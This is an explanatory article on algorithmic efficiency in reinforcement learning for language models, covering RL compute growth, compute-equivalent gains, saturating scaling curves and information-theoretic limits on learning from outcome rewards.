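# Algorithmic improvements in reinforcement learning for language models, and how far they can extend its scaling

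## How reinforcement learning is used on language models, and why its compute growth must slow

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that led to better scores more likely. Game-playing programs used it for years before it became a large part of language model training. That change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1, a "reasoning model" that learned through RL to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Over the following year developers improved such models quickly, partly by multiplying the compute (the amount of calculation) they used for RL, which was possible because they had been using so little. But once RL takes up a large share of the training budget, its compute can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Any faster progress then has to come from elsewhere, and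 better RL algorithms are an obvious candidate.

### One training step

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not directly train it to solve problems correctly. They do that in post-training, which *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last method, the model trains on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving maths problems or writing code that passes tests.

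RL researchers call the model in training the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives a probability to each next token. A single training step runs roughly like this:

1. The policy generates several rollouts, meaning complete attempts, for each problem in a batch.
2. A checking program gives each rollout an outcome reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software subtracts a baseline, often the average reward of all the attempts at that problem. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
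4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens in the others less so. The updated model then generates fresh rollouts.

The formula behind step 4 is the policy gradient. For N rollouts on a problem x it is

∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of rollout i | x and the earlier tokens)

Here J is the expected reward, Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, π is the probability that the policy gives to a token, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to raise a quantity fastest. The expected reward is a sum over every possible rollout of its probability times its reward. The logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. This makes the gradient of the sum an average over rollouts drawn from the policy, which a handful of samples can estimate.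 Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction, because the probabilities of all rollouts always sum to one.

If a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO, a widely used update rule, also divides these numbers by their standard deviation.) Suppose four of the eight attempts, including both correct ones, began by factoring an equation. The advantages of those four sum to +1 and those of the other four to −1, so the update makes the model more likely to factor first, without any information about whether factoring was what helped. Every token of a correct attempt gets the same +0.75, including any mistakes the model later corrected. Working out which steps earned the reward is the problem of credit assignment.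 If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the compute used on them would have been wasted.

The method is crude, but it works. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, pointed out in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on outcome rewards alone, with no credit for sound intermediate steps, and that the model still learned to produce long chains of reasoning.

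Figures from Anthropic give an idea of how much post-training can add. Pre-training loss measures how well the raw model predicts text, and does not depend on the RL stage (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test set-ups differed between models, and the scores don't show how much of the difference came from extra RL compute rather than better tasks or methods.

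### The argument for a slowdown

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI asked how long the rapid growth could last. He started from o3, which OpenAI released four months after o1. A chart in OpenAI's announcement showed o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, but the presenters did not say which kind of training compute they meant. Josh You took the chart to show only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on it had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. That score would be very surprising if the chart counted all training compute.

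That gives a growth rate but no absolute amount, so You turned to DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations), at a cost of about $1 million. This was some 20% of the compute DeepSeek had used to pre-train the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Other reasoning models had used far less: Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took around 10²³ FLOP of RL, under 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰. But both had first been trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so they are a poor guide to how much RL compute it takes to advance the frontier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom You also cited, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on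 the RL stage.

The largest training runs at the time exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and their compute was growing about 4x a year. RL compute was growing 10x every three to five months, if the jump from o1 to o3 was typical. It cannot outpace total training compute for long, because it is part of that total. The gap between R1's figure and a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 170-fold, and at these rates it closes in 8 to 15 months, allowing for the frontier's own growth. You's conclusion was that the growth of RL compute could slow within a year or so and would then converge on 4x a year, and that progress in reasoning models might slow with it.

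Whatever share s of training compute RL takes, moving the rest of the budget into RL can multiply RL compute by at most 1/s: a hundredfold when the share is 1%, fivefold at 20%, and twofold at 50%. The scaling runway is the period in which developers can still make this reallocation. They can extend it somewhat by running RL repeatedly on a base model they have already trained. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, which served as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Even then, the RL run has to fit within the compute that the company owns or rents.

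Josh You gave several caveats, some of which suggest the slowdown could come sooner. RL needs hard problems with checkable answers, and developers might run out of suitable ones before they run out of chips. Building the supply has been laborious. Kourabi and Patel describe one automated pipeline that began with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Research overhead is another concern. If each successful run needs many trial runs to find the right problems and reward methods, the compute used in the final run understates the total that scaling requires. Epoch AI has since found that final training runs make up only a small share of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including OpenAI. You was also unsure how well training on maths and code carries over to fuzzier work, and he knew of no rigorous scaling laws for RL on language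 models. The laboratories kept most of their own figures secret.

One of his caveats is that most of the progress in reasoning models may have come from better data or algorithms, in which case it could continue quickly even after compute growth slows.

### What the figures show by late 2026

By September 2025, rapid growth in post-training compute seemed close to its limit. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most language models had until recently received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, but that tripling post-training compute would soon be much like tripling the entire compute budget. Epoch AI doubted that the growth could continue at this pace for much more than another year.

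xAI has made the strongest public claim that RL compute has matched pre-training compute. Its *Grok 4* (July 2025) described RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, and Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI put the RL compute at ten times that of Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run it knows of. If half of that went to RL, the RL compute would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 400 times R1's figure. This is probably too high, because "pretraining scale" may well refer to chip-hours. Generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than pre-training does, so RL would perform fewer operations in the same number of hours. The total is also uncertain, since Epoch AI based its estimate on xAI statements that it calls vague.

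Elsewhere the shares vary widely. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pre-training compute for Alibaba's Qwen models, and at probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched in 2025. These analysts' estimates cover all post-training, so the RL portion would be smaller. By contrast, the coding company Cursor states that 85% of the compute in its 2026 model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an open base model, Kimi K2.5. That figure includes further pre-training on code, and Cursor does not give the RL part separately. On these numbers, some developers had room for a twentyfold increase at the start of 2026, while others may have had almost none.

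In early December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That count includes RL, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, although a commenter there noted that the largest models could still have used more. Had RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months from R1's level in January 2025, it would have reached 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by January 2026. Most of Anthropic's models clearly used less than that. The disclosure does not show whether the budget, the supply of tasks or a deliberate choice limited RL compute, or how training compute was split between pre-training and RL.

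The growth rate that RL compute converges to depends on the growth of total training compute, for which there is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, a little above the 4x that You used. Data on closed models has been thin since early 2025, so the recent part of that trend is uncertain. Company-level figures are broadly similar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that money pays for serving users.

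Growth of 4x or 5x a year may not last either. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest length that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). The world's supply of chips is also a limit. The global stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew faster. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies held 20% of the stock and quadrupled their compute each year while the world tripled its own, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year.

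### Algorithms, data and hardware

Researchers are trying to get more out of each unit of RL compute by several routes:

- Better update rules change how advantages turn into adjustments of the weights, for instance by limiting how far one batch can move the policy.
- Denser feedback scores or corrects individual steps, where an outcome reward judges only the whole rollout.
- Exploration methods keep the model's attempts varied, so that it sometimes finds solutions it would otherwise almost never sample.
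- Problem selection spends rollouts on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, since uniform results produce no gradient.
- Data reuse draws more than one update from each rollout, including rollouts from older versions of the model.
- Cheaper generation produces more rollouts per chip-hour.

An algorithmic gain, in the strict sense, is a better result that comes from changing the training procedure or its software, with the same base model, tasks, hardware and budget. A data gain comes from more, harder or more varied tasks, or from better environments, the simulated software in which a model practises working as an agent. A hardware gain comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

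Training runs usually combine these. xAI credited new infrastructure and algorithmic work together with a sixfold rise in the compute efficiency of Grok 4's training, and in the same run it expanded its checkable tasks from mainly maths and code to many more domains. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an even closer combination. As the model began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. The rule for when to raise the difficulty seems algorithmic and the tasks seem to be data, but each would be of little use without the other. Cursor also used 25 times more synthetic tasks than for the previous version. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training must rebuild it until the original tests pass.

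Phi-4-reasoning needed hardly any RL compute partly because it had already learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini, so some of its apparent efficiency came from compute used on o3-mini. Comparisons between released models mix such effects with improvements in the algorithm. A controlled experiment can isolate the algorithm by holding the tasks fixed, but it then misses any gains a new method brings by making new kinds of task usable for training.

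## What an efficiency gain is worth

A better algorithm and more compute can both raise a model's score, so researchers often express an algorithmic improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which compute would have to rise, without the innovation, to produce the same result. To calculate it, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure a model's score at training compute C with and without the innovation. They then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach the higher score, and divide C′ by C. If the old method would need five times as much compute, the gain is 5x.

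An estimated efficiency gain applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of training models to follow instructions, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900x on instruction following and no gain on many other language tests.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. Hernandez and Brown (2020) give an early example in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. By 2018, a network could match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, with 25 times less compute. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in the same period, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They considered this estimate more speculative than their measurements, partly because it applies a figure from image recognition to the very different systems that used the most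 compute.

### How much time a gain buys

If RL compute grows 4x a year after the scaling runway ends, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected, a one-off efficiency gain of e is equivalent to log(e)/log(4) years of growth. A 2x gain is equivalent to 6 months, a 4x gain to a year, and a 10x gain to about 20 months. If compute grew 5x a year instead, a 10x gain would be equivalent to 17 months, and if it grew 3x a year, 25 months.

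When RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, a 10x efficiency gain saved three to five months. After growth slows to 4x a year, the same gain lets developers reach each level of effective compute 20 months sooner, which is four to seven times the earlier saving. The gain does not change the growth rate, which stays at 4x a year.

A lasting acceleration needs new gains every year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, effective compute grows by 4g:

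| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 20 months |
| 2x | 8x | 13 months |
| 3x | 12x | 11 months |
| 10x | 40x | 7.5 months |
| about 63x | about 250x | 5 months |
| 2,500x | 10,000x | 3 months |

The last two rows match the pace of the jump from o1 to o3. To keep that up, algorithms would have to improve 63-fold to 2,500-fold every year. Epoch AI's best guess for all training software, including better data, is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, so even the top of that range falls short. The true requirement is probably higher, because the o1-to-o3 pace counts only actual compute, and RL algorithms were presumably improving too.

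These are also months of growth in RL compute, which is only part of the training budget. If RL takes half of that budget, a method that doubles its efficiency cuts the cost of training the same model by a quarter. That is worth about two and a half months of growth in the total budget, compared with the six months given by the simple formula. If pre-training stayed the same, no RL method could cut the total cost by more than half.

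### Shift, slope and ceiling

The arithmetic so far treats a gain as a constant factor, the same at every scale and every score. On a graph of score against the logarithm of compute, such a gain shifts the whole curve to the left. But an innovation can also make the curve steeper, or raise the ceiling that it approaches. One formula contains all three effects. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, introduced it for RL on language models:

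R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the score, usually the pass rate on problems kept out of training, after RL compute C. R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the available gain, A − R₀. B sets how steeply the score climbs around that point.

An innovation that halves Cmid and changes nothing else has a compute-equivalent gain of 2x everywhere on the curve, so the arithmetic above applies to it directly.

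The effect of raising B depends on scale. Going from B = 1 to B = 2 with the same Cmid doesn't change the compute needed for half of the available gain, but it cuts the compute needed for 90% of the gain by a factor of three, and for 99% by a factor of ten. Below the midpoint, the steeper curve is lower. The method with B = 2 needs three times as much compute to make the first 10% of the gain, so a researcher who could run only small experiments would reject it.

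If a new method has a higher ceiling than the old one, its compute-equivalent gain can become infinite. Suppose both methods have the same Cmid and B = 2, but the new one has 10% more available gain. Its compute-equivalent gain is 1.1x at C = Cmid, 1.35x at twice Cmid, and 3.3x at three times Cmid. Past about 3.2 times Cmid, the new method scores above the old ceiling, so no amount of compute would let the old method catch up. A very large compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean only that the old method had levelled off.

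Measurements on a plateau are fragile for the same reason. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes through its training images and 79.1% after 90. If its training had stopped after 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated an efficiency gain of 30x by 2019, instead of the 44x they reported.

### Close to the ceiling

In most of the large runs by Khatri and colleagues, the fitted value of B was between 1.6 and 2.5, so B = 2 is a reasonable example. Doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling C. At C = Cmid, a model has made 50% of the available gain, and a doubling raises that to 80%. At C = 4Cmid, it has already made 94%, and a doubling raises that only to 98.5%. If the model started at a pass rate of 30% and its ceiling is 60%, the doubling from Cmid adds 9 percentage points and the doubling from 4Cmid adds 1.3. Each doubling is still equivalent to six months of compute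 growth, but that much growth adds very little near the ceiling.

A model near its ceiling can improve much further only if the ceiling rises. The curve describes one base model training on one set of tasks, and changing either gives a new curve. Harder tasks, like those Cursor added while training Composer 2.5, put the model back on the steep part. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists data, the quality of the checking program, context length and model architecture among the things that can move the ceiling. It treats loss design, sampling, the order of tasks and numerical precision as mainly affecting efficiency. The two groups sometimes overlap, as an example below shows.

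The results of RL depend heavily on the base model. When Khatri and colleagues applied the same recipe to a larger model, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.71. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of pre-training more systematically, using chess so that they could control all the training data. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, and then ran RL on chess puzzles. A lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after a given amount of RL, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the only size with enough data to fit the saturating curve, pre-training loss also predicted the ceiling. A 1-billion-parameter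 language model trained mostly on mathematical text showed the same pattern in its scores and rate of improvement, though they did not estimate its ceiling.

If this holds for frontier models, growth in total compute helps RL in two ways, since some of the added compute goes to RL and some to a better base model with a higher ceiling. It also suggests that developers shouldn't put the whole budget into RL. In the chess experiments, the fitted law put RL's best share of compute at about 20% for smaller budgets, rising to 28% for larger ones. The best share for frontier models may be quite different, but if it is also well below 100%, RL will run out of room to scale sooner than a calculation based on the whole budget would suggest.

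It is hard to tell how close a training run is to its ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the saturating curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on maths and code levelled off, as the saturating curve had predicted. Shen and colleagues used the straight line for most of their analysis because their runs were too short to identify a ceiling. Developers keep most such curves for frontier models secret, so outsiders cannot say whether the next doubling in efficiency would add nine points or one.

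### Why separate gains rarely multiply

Papers on RL algorithms usually report one gain at a time. These gains can be multiplied together when they reduce separate factors of the total compute. EfficientNet, the network used for the 44x figure for 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half the compute per pass, and 22 × 2 = 44. Similarly, if rollouts used all the compute, a method that needs half as many rollouts and software that halves the compute per rollout would together give a 4x gain.

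Often, though, two innovations remove the same waste. Suppose half of a model's rollouts are wasted on problems that it always solves or always fails. A method that predicts and skips these problems doubles the useful rollouts per unit of compute, and so does a method that adjusts them to a suitable difficulty. Using both methods still only doubles it, because either one alone removes all of the waste.

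*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured this kind of overlap in pre-training. It changed one component of a small language model at a time, such as the optimiser or normalisation method, and recorded how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed score. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7x over an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before the Transformer. All the changes together actually gave 7.9x, about two thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. If RL innovations overlapped to the same degree, three separate doublings would give 4x instead of 8x, and would extend scaling by a year instead of 18 months.

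Khatri and colleagues found a similar case in RL. Calculating the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter model at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when they added it to a basic recipe. In a recipe that already had their other improvements, it made little difference to the same model, though it still helped a larger one.

The value of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. If two papers each report a 2x gain over plain GRPO, neither result shows whether the method would help a developer who already uses the other. A badly tuned baseline can inflate a gain. Hernandez and Brown found that just smoothing the learning rate schedule, which controls the size of each update, often changed their efficiency figures by a factor of two to four.

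The choice of baseline matters even more when gains depend on scale. According to Epoch AI, experiments from the same pre-training study show that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues considered increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, only because developers keep training them with more compute. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x, so yearly progress against that baseline is zero. A value of g that comes from an old baseline may therefore depend on compute growth, and would shrink if that growth slowed.

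No one has published a clean measurement of how efficiency gains in RL for language models change with compute, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Forethought expects these gains to increase with scale, partly because a weak model rarely succeeds at hard tasks and so has few successes to learn from, but it considers the evidence only suggestive. If so, small experiments would understate what a new method is worth at the frontier. Small experiments can also overstate a method's value. In a pre-training study that Forethought cites, filtering the data improved small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

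## Theory: how much a model can learn from each attempt

Experiments can rank RL algorithms, but they don't show how far the best one is from perfect. Information theory lets us estimate this roughly, because it gives an upper limit on how much a model can learn from each rollout. For outcome rewards, this limit is very low compared with pre-training. We can infer from this that better algorithms could make RL thousands of times more efficient, but only if a shortage of information is what limits RL.

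### Bits per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome reward answers one such question, whether the attempt succeeded, so it carries at most one bit. When the result is predictable, it carries less. For a problem with pass rate p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity, the entropy, is 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.08 bits, so the model needs about 12 rollouts to receive one bit. The same is true at p = 0.99, which is one reason to train on problems that the model solves about half the time.

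In pre-training, the text supplies the right next token at every position. If the model had given that token a probability of p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits, or 6.6 bits at p = 0.01. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this formula with the one for outcome rewards in *bits per sample*, using answers one token long. He argued that a model starting from a very low pass rate would spend most of its training at pass rates where outcome rewards carry almost no information, because each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes about the same compute. On average, the right answer carries at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who sees it also learns whether their own guess was right. Patel's formulas seem to put RL ahead when p is above 0.5 only because they compare an average over all outcomes with the information from one particular outcome.

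Long rollouts widen the gap. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimated its size in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16 bits at most, but a trained model can predict most text fairly well, so Ord estimated about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem and then receive less than one bit from the reward. That is under 0.0001 bits per token, some 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it passes or fails, the gap is another hundred times larger.

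Ord checked the figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, which he took to have about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, its weights could hold 3 bits per token. But models seem to store much less. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small model on random sequences and found that it could memorise about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.4 bits per token, and the gap would be about 4,000-fold.

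### How steeply RL improves with compute

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) added an empirical claim that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to improve a model as much as 100 times more inference compute, the compute it uses when answering. Ord based this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which both show accuracy on AIME rising roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, over a hundredfold range. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. Because the RL line is about half as steep, Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement. A chart from the o3 launch, for another version of AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

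Ord rounded generously from his own readings, which imply that a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times more RL compute on the o1 chart and 7,400 times more on the o3 chart. The evidence is also very limited, because both RL curves come from one company and one competition. The o3 chart joins the curves of two models, so better data or methods may explain part of the rise. RL also teaches models to reason at greater length, so some of the gain on the training charts may come from inference compute.

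Ord found some support for his rule on other benchmarks. o3 matched o1 with about a third as many tokens, which is what the rule predicts for a tenfold increase in RL. GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third as many tokens, but this fits the rule only if GPT-5 received ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed the amount.

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord drew on two earlier studies, one of them on board games, which had estimated that it takes 1,000 times more inference compute to match 100 times more training compute. Combining this with his own rule, he estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the increase between early GPT generations. On this estimate, RL compute would have to grow as the cube of pre-training compute.

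### Why low information need not flatten the curve

Ord wrote that this poor scaling was consistent with how little information outcome rewards carry. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied that a constant inefficiency cannot explain it, because that would only shift the curve. If a score follows a + b log C, where C is compute, making compute 10,000 times less effective subtracts b log 10,000 from the score and leaves the slope b unchanged. RL improves more slowly with each tenfold increase in compute only if its inefficiency grows during training.

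Hilton suggested three reasons why it might. The first is that each reward carries less information as a model approaches a 100% pass rate, but pre-training text also becomes more predictable as a model learns, so this may not be a disadvantage of RL in particular. The second is that a model can overfit to its RL tasks, so that later training helps less on the benchmark. The third is that rollouts get longer, so the model generates more tokens for each reward, which is clearly a disadvantage of RL.

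Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit, and calculated how much of the difference longer rollouts could explain. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, the average response grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If length is proportional to the number of steps t, total compute is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + t, or roughly t²/2. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. Hilton gave the general rule that if length grows as tᵏ, RL needs k + 1 times as many tenfold increases in compute as it would if length stayed constant.

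Longer rollouts could therefore explain a power of 2 relative to pre-training, but not Ord's figure of 3. Hilton guessed that the true figure was between 1.5 and 2. To match a hundredfold increase in pre-training, RL compute would have to grow 1,000-fold at a power of 1.5, 10,000-fold at 2, and a millionfold at 3. Neither Ord nor Hilton fitted his figure to a proper set of training curves.

Hilton also expected the slope to improve. While RL was cheap, developers found it easier to add compute than to build new tasks. As compute becomes the larger expense, they have more reason to invest in data, which would reduce overfitting. A curriculum of increasingly hard problems could keep rewards informative, and developers could also control the length of rollouts.

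On Ord's assumptions, controlling rollout length would be unusually valuable. If length stays constant, 100 times more compute allows 100 times more training steps. If rollouts grow during training, the same increase in steps would take 10,000 times more compute. The compute-equivalent gain from constant length is therefore 100x at that scale, and it keeps rising as runs get larger. But this assumes that a model learns as much from a step on short rollouts as from one on long rollouts, which is unlikely for problems that need long reasoning.

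### How many bits RL needs

The rewards in a large RL run carry little information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned to reason through RL alone, trained on 5.3 million rollouts. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, pointed out that the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. The company reasoned that RL should therefore need to change very little of a model. It tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. Even the smallest standard adapter, with about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, matched full training on maths problems.

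Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, training only 13 parameters (208 bits in total) of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%. Part of the gain from RL may come from learning the answer format, since the untrained model already scored 88% with another test set-up in the same paper. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pre-training. On six maths benchmarks combined, however, training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full training.

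A shortage of bits clearly did not limit the GSM8K run. The rewards from its some 90,000 rollouts could have carried hundreds of times more information than the 13 numbers could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL can work with few bits because nearly all of them are relevant. Across many attempts, features that affect success correlate with the reward, while the effects of other features average out. A worked solution contains far more information but doesn't show which parts matter. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an explicitly speculative essay, extends this idea by suggesting that most of what a model learns in pre-training has little to do with any given task, while RL bits concern only whether it succeeds. It adds that this works only when a strong base model is already close to the desired behaviour.

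Ord allowed for much of this. He stressed that his figures were upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. He guessed that RL teaches narrow skills very well, and that the lack of information shows up as a lack of breadth, which benchmarks on the trained skills would not detect.

Tan and colleagues measured what a model stores under each kind of training. On three-digit addition, supervised training and GRPO both raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 77% to about 94% or 95%. The supervised model stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO model stored about 57, so the extra bits added almost no accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers planted secret codes that the model could not work out from the question. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. Even for codes that appeared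 64 times in the training set, at most ten of the 1,536 answers the GRPO model sampled per code were correct. The experiments used one small model and artificial tasks, but they indicate that GRPO stores enough bits to strengthen what a model already does but far too few to teach it something it almost never produces.

A small change can also take many attempts to find. A ten-digit combination takes only 33 bits to write down, but someone who learns only whether each guess is right will need about 5 billion guesses on average. Fuller feedback makes the problem much easier. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an adapter with under 0.5% of the base model's parameters learned to match an RL-trained model on two maths benchmarks after training on just 100 problems, because it could copy that model's probabilities for every token. This method still requires an earlier RL run to produce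 the model being copied.

### Limits that no update rule can remove

Mathematicians have made the guessing problem precise. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, consider a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each problem has a single correct response. If the base model gives that response a probability of α, a form of policy gradient can bring the error down to ε with a number of reward checks proportional to

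(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the wrong ones. When α falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the first term grows 10,000-fold. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the worst-case cost grows exponentially with the length of the response. With 10 possible tokens at each of 20 positions, it is proportional to 10²⁰.

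In the worst case, any algorithm that uses only outcome rewards needs a number of checks at least proportional to how poorly the base model covers the good answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove this lower bound, which matches the upper bound, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a similar one for a related setting.

Feedback on each token greatly reduces the number of attempts a model needs. In the 20-token example, a checker that confirms each correct token in turn reduces the number from 10²⁰ to about 200, because the model can find the tokens one at a time. The theorem assumes a perfect checker, which is rarely available for real tasks.

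More feedback does not always help, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies learners that receive a score for each of m segments of an episode. If the scores are pass or fail, the reward lost while learning depends on exp(H·r/(2m)), where H is the episode's length and r the largest reward per step. With H·r = 20, going from one segment to four reduces this factor from 22,000 to 12. But if each score is the sum of the rewards in its segment, adding segments hardly helps, which counting bits alone would not predict.

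Choosing problems well can also greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a learner that samples equally on every problem with one that concentrates on the problems it still gets wrong. If the base model finds the correct reasoning at least once in C attempts, concentrating on those problems reduces the number of rollouts from about dC/ε to dC + d/ε, where ε is the target error and d measures the complexity of the set of models the learner can choose from. With C = 1,000 and a target error of 1%, that is a 90-fold reduction. The comparison overstates the practical gain, because the sampling model in the theory never improves, whereas in real RL it gets better at finding solutions during training. Many developers also already skip problems that the model always solves or always fails. The method still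 needs about dC rollouts, and it excludes problems that the base model essentially never solves.
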